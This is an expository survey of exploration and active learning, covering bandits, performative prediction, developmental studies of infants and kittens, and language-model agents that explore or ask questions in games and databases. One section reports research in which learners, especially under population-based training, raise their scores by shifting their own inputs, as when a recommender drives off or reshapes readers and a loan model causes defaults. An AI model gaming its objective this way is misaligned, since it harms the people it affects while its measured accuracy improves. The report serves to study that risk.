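In DAgger, the expert supplies the right answer for every situation, but a learner without an expert sees only the result of the action it took. The standard model of this problem is a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward only from the option it chose.

Suppose option A succeeds 60 percent of the time. Option B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be 30 or 80 percent. B's expected success rate is 55 percent, so a learner that maximizes only its chance of success in the next round picks A. It will pick A in every later round too, because choosing A gives it no information about B. Over 100 rounds, it averages 60 successes.

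Another learner tries B ten times and stays with it if it succeeds at least six times. It expects 5.5 successes from these trials, 0.5 fewer than from A. It keeps B about 97 percent of the time if B is the better option, and about 5 percent of the time if B is worse. Its expected total is 67.6 successes over 100 rounds. Over only 12 rounds, it is 6.9, compared with 7.2 from always choosing A. The trials raise the expected total if there are at least 16 rounds, so the right amount of exploration depends on how long the learner can use what it finds out.

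Bad luck can also end exploration too early. A learner that tries B once and then always picks the option with the better record will abandon B if that first try fails, which happens 20 percent of the time even if B is the better option. Its estimate for B then stays at zero. Jiang and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a learner that trains on its own experience reinforces behaviour that is only locally optimal. The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then, but this becomes inefficient in long tasks. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, only one random attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average.

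### Predictions that change the outcome

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice determines what it observes, but not how good the options are. In other settings, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan and charges her a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its own use, so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

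Their example is a biased coin, but the same formulas fit a bank with two equally large groups of applicants. While the bank treats everyone alike, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other default. Suppose that a prediction above 50 percent adds two points to a group's original default rate for every ten points above 50, and a prediction below 50 percent subtracts two points for every ten points below. A model trained on the old data predicts 70 and 30 percent. Once the bank uses it, the rates become 74 and 26 percent. Retraining on those rates changes them to 74.8 and 25.2 percent, and with further retraining they settle at 75 and 25 percent, where the predictions are correct.

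However, these correct predictions do not have the lowest performative risk. If loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0, the optimal model predicts default rates of about 83 and 17 percent. The actual default rates then become about 77 and 23 percent, so the model is wrong about both groups. Its average loss is still lower than that of the correct predictions because it makes outcomes easier to predict, partly by causing more defaults in the riskier group.

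Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and they develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data both times, so their theory leaves out changes unrelated to the model.

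### Improving a score by changing the inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner will exploit its influence on its own data. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict or by changing what people like to read. Driving readers away causes covariate shift, and changing their tastes causes concept shift. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when an effective collision warning makes collisions rarer in the data.

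An incentive to cause a shift can exist without affecting the learner. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a task in which a program predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes constant in the next round and is easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance in the next. Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, because each update reduced only the current error.

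The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made their later tasks easier, although the researchers had not changed the measure of performance. Learners that did this performed better in the comparison, so the selection favoured them.

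A learner's own biased sample can also lead to such behaviour. In another test, an agent meant to maximise only its present reward chose in each round between cooperating and defecting. Defecting always gave half a point more immediately, but cooperating raised the next round's reward by one point. Three of five agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, with no population involved. They usually repeated their last action, so they mostly experienced cooperating after cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and defecting after defection, which gave −½. This made cooperation look at least as good as defection.

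Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They built the shifts into the simulation, so the presence of shifts is not a finding, but population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made it change its readers faster. It also produced more shift at the same level of accuracy, but only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the opportunity to influence readers. Rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, mostly removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

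### Why a fixed test cannot settle the matter

A fixed test contains inputs from before the new system was in use. The bank can score every model on its old records, but those records date from when it treated everyone alike. The table gives the average squared error of three models on the old records and in use.

| Predicted default rates | Error on old records | Actual rates in use | Error in use |
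|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.213 | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 0.228 | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The order reverses. Neither more old records nor reweighting the applicants would help, because the same applicant's chance of default has changed. The ranking in use also differs from a ranking by benefit to the applicants, since the model with the lowest error raises defaults most in the riskier group.

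Records of an earlier system's decisions can sometimes replace a trial of a new system if the earlier system acted partly at random and stored the probabilities of its choices. An evaluator can then give more weight to the cases in which the earlier system did what the new one would do. This works for single decisions but quickly becomes impractical for long tasks. If the two systems' choices match half the time at each step, only about one record in a thousand matches for ten steps, and practically none matches for 100.

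Ross and colleagues make the same point about imitation learning, where the only way to sample the situations a learner will get into is to let it act. A tester can do this in a simulator, if she trusts it to respond as the world would, or in a limited trial. The trial has to last long enough for the system's influence to appear. In Krueger's news simulation, it typically took a few hundred steps for nearly all the remaining readers to be of one type.

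## Experiments with people and animals that choose what they see

In the theory of active learning, choosing examples helps only because it produces more informative ones. A person who chooses what to look at might also benefit from the act of choosing, for instance by paying more attention. Comparing her with someone who receives random examples can't separate these effects, because the two people differ both in what they see and in whether they chose it.

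A yoked control separates the effect of seeing better examples from the effect of choosing them. The yoked learner receives the same inputs that another learner chose, in the same order. Suppose that on a final test choosers score 85 percent, their yoked partners 75 percent, and people given random examples 72 percent. The partners' 3-point lead over the random group comes from better examples, and the choosers' 10-point lead over their partners comes from having chosen. The second effect can have several causes. Choosers may be more alert, and they also see each example when they have a reason to want it, while their partners see it at a time that suited someone else.

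### Walking kittens and carried kittens

Held and Hein (1963) used this design with kittens that had grown up in the dark. They put pairs of kittens in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism moved the other along with it, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried ones showed no sign of being able to. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills develop only if an animal's own movements produce what it sees.

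One objection was that being carried might have made the kittens timid or sluggish. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by letting each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. The kittens passed the cliff test only with the eye that had been open while they walked. A generally timid kitten would have failed with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that carried kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens that couldn't walk about watch toy cars race round a track. Others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to perceive depth, so walking isn't necessary for it. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not learn. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule out the attention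 explanation, because a kitten may pay less attention whenever it is carried.

Experiments with adults raise a different doubt, about whether this research concerns choice at all. Held and Bossom (1961) had people wear prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around adjusted to the shift, but those who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a follow-up by Held and Mikaelian (1964), people who controlled the wheelchair themselves also failed to adjust, even though they could choose where to go. Held argued that the brain has to learn how each movement changes what the eyes receive, and that steering a wheelchair gives no practice at walking. Several other teams found that people adapted just as well when they were moved passively, and some found adaptation without any movement.

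The carried kitten could not choose where to go, and its own steps did not control how its view changed. The carousel experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it is weak evidence that animals learn more by choosing informative inputs.

### Choosing examples of a category

Markant and Gureckis (2014) tested the effect of choice more directly, with adults who learned to sort shapes into two categories. The shapes varied in size and in the angle of a line. One group, the selectors, set the size and angle of each shape and then found out its category. A second group, the receivers, got randomly generated shapes, and a third group of yoked learners got the shapes that a selector had made.

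The selectors learned better than both other groups when the category depended on one feature, such as size, but not when it depended on a combination of size and angle. If they did better only because they were more motivated or alert, they should have done better on both problems.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the results to how people test their ideas. Suppose shapes wider than 5 centimetres belong to category A. Ann suspects that size matters and has narrowed the cut-off to between 4 and 6 centimetres, so she makes a shape 5 centimetres wide, and learning its category halves her range. Her yoked partner Ben suspects that angle matters, but he gets shapes about 5 centimetres wide at whatever angles Ann happened to leave them, which may never test his idea. Random shapes would at least have varied in angle. Another person's choices can therefore be less useful than one's own, even when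 that person chose well.

This disadvantage arises for learners who consider only one or a few rules at a time. It doesn't follow from the mathematics of active learning, because a label rules out the same cut-offs whoever asked for it. A learner that kept track of every possible rule would therefore do equally well as a selector or as a yoked partner. Considering so few rules at a time could also explain why selecting didn't help when both features mattered. People tend to try rules about a single feature first, and a shape chosen to test such a rule may not help locate a boundary that depends on both.

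### What holds an infant's attention

Infants can control what they see by looking away. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of simple events, such as objects appearing from boxes, and recorded when each infant stopped looking. They compared this with how surprising each event was under an ideal-observer model based on counts of the earlier events.

The usual measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave to the event. Suppose there are three boxes, and the observer starts by counting one imaginary appearance for each. After ten real appearances from the left box, the observer gives the left box a probability of 11/13 for the next appearance, so another one there carries only 0.24 bits of surprise. An appearance from the right box has a probability of 1/13 and carries 3.7 bits.

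Kidd and colleagues found that infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. This would be a sensible policy for a learner with limited time, since very predictable events have little left to teach and very surprising ones may be too hard to learn from. An infant who followed it would soon look away from a television showing random static. But the study measured only looking, so it does not show that infants learned more from the moderately predictable events they watched longest.

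### What toddlers show themselves

Older children can also change what they see by picking things up. Researchers have recorded what these children see with small cameras worn on the head. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) compares these recordings with the image sets used to train computer vision systems.

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures in each of its ten categories, but a child's experience is far less even. During the first year, the three people an infant sees most account for about 80 percent of all the faces in the recordings. A few kinds of object are also in view very often, and most kinds rarely. Image sets mostly contain single pictures of many different objects, which developers usually shuffle before training, whereas a toddler gets many views of the same cup, one after another. People also took the photographs to look good to adults, so they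 reflect how a mature visual system frames a scene.

Toddlers simplify what they see when they handle objects. Because they have short arms and lean in to look, a single object often fills their view, so they don't have to pick it out from a cluttered background. Their views of that object also vary a great deal. In one study that Smith and Slone describe, 15-month-olds who produced more varied views of toys during play knew more object names six months later. That is a correlation, and children who develop faster might both play more actively with toys and learn words more quickly.

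In a computational experiment, researchers recorded the same play sessions with cameras on the toddlers' and the parents' heads, then trained copies of a standard neural network on one set of images or the other. The networks trained on the toddlers' images learned to recognise the toys better and generalised better. Neither group of networks selected its own images, so the advantage came from the images themselves. Yoked learners had a similar advantage over people given random examples, but the comparison here is with an adult's view.

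The changes between a toddler's successive views may matter too. Researchers raised newly hatched chicks with a single rotating object. The chicks could later recognise it from new angles, but only if its appearance had changed slowly and smoothly. Smith and Slone expected toddlers' views of objects to meet this condition, because hands and solid objects can't jump from one position to another. As of 2017, nobody had done the analyses needed to check.

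Toddlers' views are also biased towards certain angles. Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) measured this in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, using 3,664 images from 90 children aged 12 to 38 months, who each explored one or more of four simple objects. For each image, a coder turned a computer model of the object until it matched the child's view. The researchers measured the angle between the object's longest axis and the child's line of sight, which is 90 degrees for a pencil held sideways-on, with its full length showing, and zero for one pointing at the eye.

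The long axis was within 10 degrees of perpendicular in 37 percent of the images. If the children had turned the objects at random, the figure would have been 17 percent (the sine of 10 degrees). Even the random figure is fairly high because there are many more directions at right angles to a line than along it. The long axis was also within 10 degrees of horizontal in 20 percent of images and of vertical in 15 percent, compared with about 11 percent each for random rotations.

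Pereira and colleagues connect this to the old problem of how a brain could work out an object's solid shape from changing flat images. An older theory holds that the brain describes a shape relative to its longest axis. In the toddlers' images, that axis usually matched the longest direction of the flat outline, so a visual system could have found it easily. The match was almost as close in random rotations, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.92 for the toddlers. The toddlers' images more often showed the axis at nearly full length and in one of two positions.

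Nobody has yet tested whether these biases help children learn shapes. The researchers also say that the four objects, which were simple and symmetrical, may be the best case for finding such a bias. If the biases help, children would learn shape more efficiently from a restricted set of views than from a complete one. That would qualify the usual preference for larger and more varied training data, which the results on CLIP seemed to support. The two findings need not conflict, since CLIP benefited from variety across kinds of pictures, while the toddlers restricted their views of individual objects.

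Children eventually learn to generalise from very few examples. Smith and Slone report that a two-year-old who hears the name of one green tractor will recognise red and antique tractors as tractors, but not backhoes. This ability develops after a child has slowly learned 50 to 150 object names. Younger children developed it early after intensive training with objects grouped by shape, so experience contributes to it. Adults chose the objects in that experiment, so the result supports the value of suitable inputs but not the value of children choosing their own.

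### A teacher program and a child's toys

The order of a child's experiences might also help. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied order with a teacher program that chooses the next example for a simple learning program, the student.

Let w be the student's current parameters, w* the parameters it should end up with, and g the gradient for an example, which determines how the example changes w. With a step size of η, one example changes the squared distance between w and w* by

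η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩.

The first term measures the example's difficulty for the student, and the second measures how far it moves the student in the right direction. The teacher picks the example that makes the sum as low as possible. Suppose the squared distance is 1 and η is 0.1. An example whose gradient has length 2 and points exactly in the right direction changes the squared distance by 0.04 − 0.4, leaving 0.64. A harder example with a gradient of length 5, of which only 1 is in the right direction, changes it by 0.25 − 0.2, leaving the student slightly further away. The teacher therefore tends to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones as the student improves.

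Liu and colleagues applied this to head-camera recordings of four one-year-olds playing with ten toys. The distribution was again very uneven, with a toy frog in 2,108 of the 3,992 frames and a doll in 34. The student learned to name the toy in each frame faster from the teacher's selection than from frames in random order. The teacher was not designed to imitate a child, but its selection contained long runs of the same toy with gradual changes between frames, much like a child's recording.

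The experiment shows that order can matter to a simple learner and that a good order can resemble a child's. But the researchers judged the resemblance by eye, and the sequence that beat random order was the teacher's. They did not report how a student would do with the frames in the order a child had seen them. The teacher also knew the correct final parameters, which no child or caregiver does. The student received its images through a network already trained on ImageNet, so it did not learn to see from the recordings.

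### Bodies and caregivers

Children only partly choose what they see. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, point out that newborns mostly see what their caregivers bring into view, and that crawling infants see a lot of floor. Each new skill, such as sitting or walking, changes what infants can see, whether or not they want a different view.

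It can be hard to tell whether infants see something because they prefer to look at it or because of where their parents put them. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024) compared 25,000 head-camera images from ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks with as many from ten adults. Simple scenes with few edges made up 73 percent of the infants' images and 52 percent of the adults'. Over 80 percent of the infants' simplest and clearest images showed things like windows, doors, walls and lights. Young infants prefer such patterns in the laboratory, so they may have turned their heads towards them at home. But they can't move from place to place, and a baby whose parents often lay it on its back will see a lot of ceiling lights whatever it prefers.

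Toddlers' bias toward certain views may also partly reflect which grips are comfortable. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, the object's long axis was near perpendicular in 40 percent of images when the child held the object with both hands and in 32 percent when the child used one. An earlier experiment suggests that vision contributes as well. When researchers put objects inside transparent spheres, which made every view equally easy to hold, toddlers favoured certain views even more strongly.

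Even when infants select what they look at, they may not be doing so in order to learn. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, showed 12-month-olds scenes from other infants' head cameras, taken at moments when a parent had named a toy. The scenes contained 10 to 15 objects on average. Some infants heard a sentence naming the toy and others heard nothing. The infants looked at the scenes selectively, but neither hearing the sentence nor knowing the word made them more likely to look at the named toy. They looked at it more when it stood out, for example because it was large.

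This can still be useful. A toddler who holds a toy close makes it look large, and if a parent names the toy at that moment, the child is probably looking at it. Neither of them needs to have worked out what the child should learn next. Dupoux and colleagues hold up the toddler as a learner that directs itself, but some of that direction may come from short arms, a tendency to look at large objects and an attentive parent.

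## Experiments with agents that explore and ask questions

Toddlers get many useful views because their short arms keep what they hold close to their eyes and their parents show them objects. Artificial agents lack both advantages, so their designers have to find another way to make them explore.

### Rewarding surprise

Pathak and colleagues (2017) gave reinforcement learning agents an extra reward for meeting things they could not predict. The method repeats four steps:

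1. The agent observes its situation and acts.
2. A second network, the predictor, predicts what the agent will observe next.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the predictor's error.
4. The predictor trains on what actually happened.

The last step lowers the reward for visiting familiar places. If the error is 1 in a new room and falls to 0.1 after many visits, an unvisited corridor gives ten times as much reward as the room, and the agent learns to go to the corridor.

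A television showing random static defeats the simplest version of this scheme. Suppose each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, however long the predictor trains. Once the predictor's error everywhere else is below 0.25, the agent gets the most reward by watching the television.

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep agents that seek out prediction errors from being drawn to random static. Their predictor forecast only those features of a scene that help to identify the agent's last action, which excludes static unrelated to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues (2018) tested agents in a maze with a television that the agent could switch to a random new channel. Because the agent's action changed the picture, the features no longer excluded it, and the television greatly slowed the agents' progress. A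 prediction error indicates that the predictor lacks information, but not whether more observation would supply it.

Language model agents usually have no such reward when people use them. To seek information well, an agent has to notice that it lacks information, choose a query that would supply it, and use the answer. A good result on a test of these abilities can come from the model itself, from extra training, or from code researchers put around the model.

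### Bandits described in a prompt

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The prompt described the options, the model picked one, and the researchers added the result to the next prompt. The model's parameters never changed, so anything it learned had to come from the prompt.

Of the many combinations of model and prompt, only one explored satisfactorily. It was GPT-4 with a prompt that included an instruction to reason step by step and, in place of the list of past rounds, a summary calculated by outside code, such as "option B: 3 tries, 1 success". In most of the other combinations, the model often settled on an option early and never went back to the best one.

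In the successful combination, GPT-4 explored once added code had summarized the history as counts and averages, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in using the history. The code was easy to write because counts and averages contain everything that matters in a simple bandit, but few real problems have such a convenient summary.

A follow-up, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), tested separately how well language models explore and how well they use data they already have. The models were worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best option from past results. They were more helpful when there were too many options to list and the options had meaningful descriptions, because the models could suggest sensible ones to try.

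### Asking questions in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared people and newer models in a game in which the quality of each question can be measured. A Captain looks for four hidden ships, two to five squares long, on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn the Captain fires at a square or asks a question. A partner, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and three language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards.

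The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces the Captain's uncertainty about the board. Let p be the probability, given everything the Captain knows, that the true answer is yes. Let ε be the chance that the Spotter gives the wrong answer, which Grand and colleagues set at 0.1. The gain in bits is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

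The first term is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will say, and the second is the part of it that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. Suppose the Captain asks whether there is a ship in row C, and half of the boards still possible have one. The chance of hearing "yes" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the maximum for any question here. If only one possible board in eight has a ship there, the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.2 and the gain is 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits. If the Captain already knows the answer, the gain is zero.

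After hearing "yes", an ideal Captain multiplies the probability of each board that fits the answer by 0.9 and that of every other board by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1. In the one-in-eight case, this raises the probability of a ship in row C from 12.5 to 56 percent. These weights allow for wrong answers, which do occur. One human Spotter said the orange ship was vertical when it was not, and the answer led the Captain straight to the green ship.

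Grand and colleagues wrote code that does these calculations on a large sample of possible boards. They used it to help the models in three ways:

- **Questions:** the model proposes up to ten questions, and the code picks the one with the highest expected gain.
- **Shots:** the code fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- **Decisions:** the code compares the best chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the expected best chance after one more question. If these are 30 percent and 0.95 × 40 = 38 percent, it asks.

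The table gives the average information per question, the share of questions with no expected gain, and a targeting score that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Bits per question | Useless questions | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama, code picks questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
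| Llama, code picks shots | 0.266 | 14.6% | 0.685 |
| Llama, code picks both | 0.479 | 0.1% | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, code picks both | 0.501 | 0.3% | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, code picks both | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.722 |
| Code alone, no questions | – | – | 0.614 |

Llama-4-Scout, an inexpensive model from Meta, gained 0.227 bits per question when the code picked its questions, but its targeting score hardly moved. It had better information and could not turn it into better shots. (The paper's summary puts this gain next to a figure of 94.2 percent of the possible maximum. That percentage fits GPT-5, while Llama reached about 88 percent.)

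Letting the code pick the shots raised Llama's score by 0.318. The code scored 0.614 without any questions, by calculating where ships of the given lengths could fit, so most of the improvement came from better knowledge of the board rather than better use of the answers. Llama's own questions added about 0.07 to the code's score, and better questions added about 0.06 more.

People asked about eight questions per game and scored almost exactly the same as the code that asked none. Their questions were useful, but the people were probably less exact than the code at working out where to fire.

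With all three kinds of help, Llama scored 0.764. It beat people in 82 percent of comparisons on the same boards and beat GPT-5 in 67 percent, at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost. Most of this skill comes from the added code, which relies on a hand-written program that generates legal boards. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that in less tidy settings an agent might have to learn such a model of the world. GPT-5, by contrast, asked good questions and used the answers well without help, and the code barely improved its score.

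The game is a weaker test of whether an agent notices that it needs information. Llama used nearly all its questions early, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. Grand and colleagues associate this restraint with skill, but the game doesn't penalize questions, and the human pairs who asked more tended to score higher. A Captain who leaves seven questions unused may therefore be wasting them.

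The same researchers tested Llama and GPT-4o on a version of *Guess Who?* in which a player has eight yes-or-no questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Seven questions that each halved the remaining candidates would be enough, since they can distinguish 128 characters. The eighth allows for some less even splits.

| Success rate | Model alone | Code picks questions | Code picks the guess | Code picks both |
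|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 30.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 90.0% |

The total gains were 42.4 and 28.3 percentage points. This game separates the abilities better than Battleship does, because a player who asks no questions will guess correctly only 1 percent of the time. Llama's 25-point gain from a calculated guess must therefore come from better use of the answers. GPT-4o's 5-point gain could be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 60 games and has a standard error of about 6 points.

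An agent that asks questions also depends on whoever answers them. When language models played the Spotter and answered 931 questions that people had asked, their unaided accuracy ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 92.8 percent for OpenAI's o3, compared with 92.5 percent for people. Many models did worse when a question depended on earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" Accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the models reasoned and then wrote a short program to compute the answer.

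### Exploring before there is a task

A Captain in Battleship knows from the start what information is missing, but the agents in *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had no goal beyond gathering as much useful information as they could. Each agent explored three text environments: a simulated household, a science laboratory, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. It could take up to 100 actions.

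The researchers made a checklist for each environment of the places, objects and rules that a competent explorer should discover. An agent that finds 12 of 40 items has 30 percent coverage. They then gave the explorer's findings to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same environment. Because this second model was always the same, any difference in its success came from the explorer.

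| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the small model's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Some explorers stopped too early, but using nearly all the available actions did not ensure good coverage. In the laboratory, Llama 3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used about 98 of their 100 actions, but Llama covered 34 percent of the checklist and Claude covered 89 percent. The small model did slightly worse with the open models' findings than with none, presumably because sketchy notes distracted it. Many of these differences are only a point or two, so the clearest result is Claude's large advantage.

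Reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Such training does not reward an agent for looking at anything the task doesn't require. Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring the household after about 12 actions, compared with 37 before the training.

Ye and colleagues therefore added training that rewarded coverage, with one attempt at exploration for about every five attempts at tasks. Both kinds of training run several attempts from the same starting point and reinforce those that score above the group's average. When trained only on tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 73.9 percent of the time, and exploring first did not help it. With the mixed training, it succeeded 77.2 percent of the time when it went straight to the task and 79.5 percent when it explored first.

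More than half of that improvement appeared without any separate exploration phase, perhaps because the agent seems to have become better at detecting when something was not working. In failed attempts after training on tasks alone, 63 percent of its actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. After the mixed training, repeats in failed attempts fell to 25 percent, and it recovered from about 20 percent of errors.

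This skill came from training, which depended on checklists of what was worth finding. Ye and colleagues also tested the agents in the same three kinds of environment used for training. A better test of novelty used altered households, with moved objects, extra distractions and new conditions for some actions. The agent with mixed training lost less performance there than the one trained only on tasks, and exploring first helped it further. But in the ordinary household, when either agent explored for only ten steps, the small model that received the findings became less successful.

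### Investigating without a question

A large database contains too much to read in full, so an investigator has to decide what deserves attention. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, using hospital records, data from wearable devices, and the financial reports of American companies. The model receives a brief description of the tables, tools for querying them, and an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048." It then decides what to look for and when to stop.

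The databases also came with doctors' notes, survey answers or written company reports, which the researchers withheld. GPT-5 mini extracted 2,058 facts from these texts, choosing ones that a good analysis of the remaining data could support. Experts then checked the facts. A model's score is the share of these facts that its findings support. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 47.7 percent, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 38.8, GLM-4.6 with 37.5 and GPT-5.2 with 37.1. The weakest model scored 12.3 percent.

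No checklist can include every worthwhile finding, so a model with a low score might have found other things. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to compare the usefulness of the models' unlisted findings, and the ranking was close to the original one. This result is reassuring, but the check was not independent, because GPT-5 mini had also drawn up the checklist facts and done the scoring. On the hospital and company data, its scoring agreed well with that of human annotators.

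Among the Qwen2.5 models, ten times as many parameters raised the score by less than 3 percent, and a longer context window did not reliably help. Newer Qwen models that use only 3 or 4 billion parameters at a time generally explored for longer or reached higher scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at reasoning and acting as an agent. That is plausible, but the generations differ in many other ways, and Qwen3-Next, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, has 80 billion in total. The comparison within Qwen2.5 is less affected by such differences, but it covers only models without much training as agents.

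In the most informative experiment, Qwen3-Next received an explicit question about each hidden fact. The first column of numbers shows the scores for the findings it wrote after each step of its open investigation, and the second shows the scores for its final report.

| Data | Step-by-step findings | Final report | With the question given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.8% | 20.8% | 27.1% |
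| Company reports | 45.6% | 31.1% | 70.6% |
| Wearable devices | 35.4% | 32.9% | 32.0% |

Not knowing what to look for was a large part of the difficulty with the companies. The model still missed nearly three quarters of the facts in the hospital records when it was given the question, so it must also have struggled to query or interpret the data. The open investigation is also at an unfair disadvantage, because an explicit question reveals which facts the testers care about. The gap between the two scores therefore measures both how well the model notices what matters and how closely its choices match the checklist.

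Annotators who examined 206 missed facts attributed 58 percent to insufficient exploration. Some models never opened the relevant table, often because they stopped too soon, while others found the right data but did not investigate it further. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the data, drawing conclusions it did not support, or getting lost in repeated debugging.

Giving the model a notebook or more reasoning did not reliably help. A notebook of earlier findings improved Qwen3-Next's results on the wearable data but worsened them on the other two databases. On the company data, more reasoning before each step cut the number of steps from about 28 to 12 and improved the final reports, but made the step-by-step findings worse. The contrast with Battleship makes sense, because the code there could list possible boards and calculate the value of a question, while nobody can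 list everything that might be true of a patient.

### Whether agents are the remedy

Wang and colleagues argue that agents able to seek information are the missing remedy for out-of-distribution failures. One reason they give is that different shifts need different responses. A question about yesterday's news needs a search, a twenty-digit multiplication needs a calculator, and an unfamiliar kind of medical image needs an adapted model. Unlike a method that always adjusts the model, an agent can choose among these responses.

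Their formal argument is that access to outside resources can only enlarge the set of inputs a system can handle. But it requires only that some successful sequence of searches and tool calls exists, not that the agent finds it. The experiments measure how well agents use the resources available to them. In Battleship, Llama could ask the same 15 questions with and without the added code, but it scored 0.764 with the code and 0.367 without it.

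Wang and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will solve the problem, and reply that scaling cannot give a model facts that appeared after its training. They are right about the missing facts, but their reply doesn't address the skill of looking for them. GPT-5's questions and Claude's exploration show that some models already have much of this skill without special code, although the Qwen2.5 results suggest that size is not its main source.

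Another objection is that agents are slow. Wang and colleagues answer that the full procedure needs to run only when the system flags an input as unfamiliar. The approach therefore depends on the system's ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs, which these experiments test least directly. A model that confidently gives an outdated answer will not flag the input, so it will not use its search tool.

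An agent that searches can also take in bad information. Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026), in *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, found that the agent may then be unable to undo the damage. In their system, one language model solves tasks using a collection of written notes. A second model reads the results and edits the notes, using Wikipedia and a web browser to find missing information. The models' parameters stay fixed.

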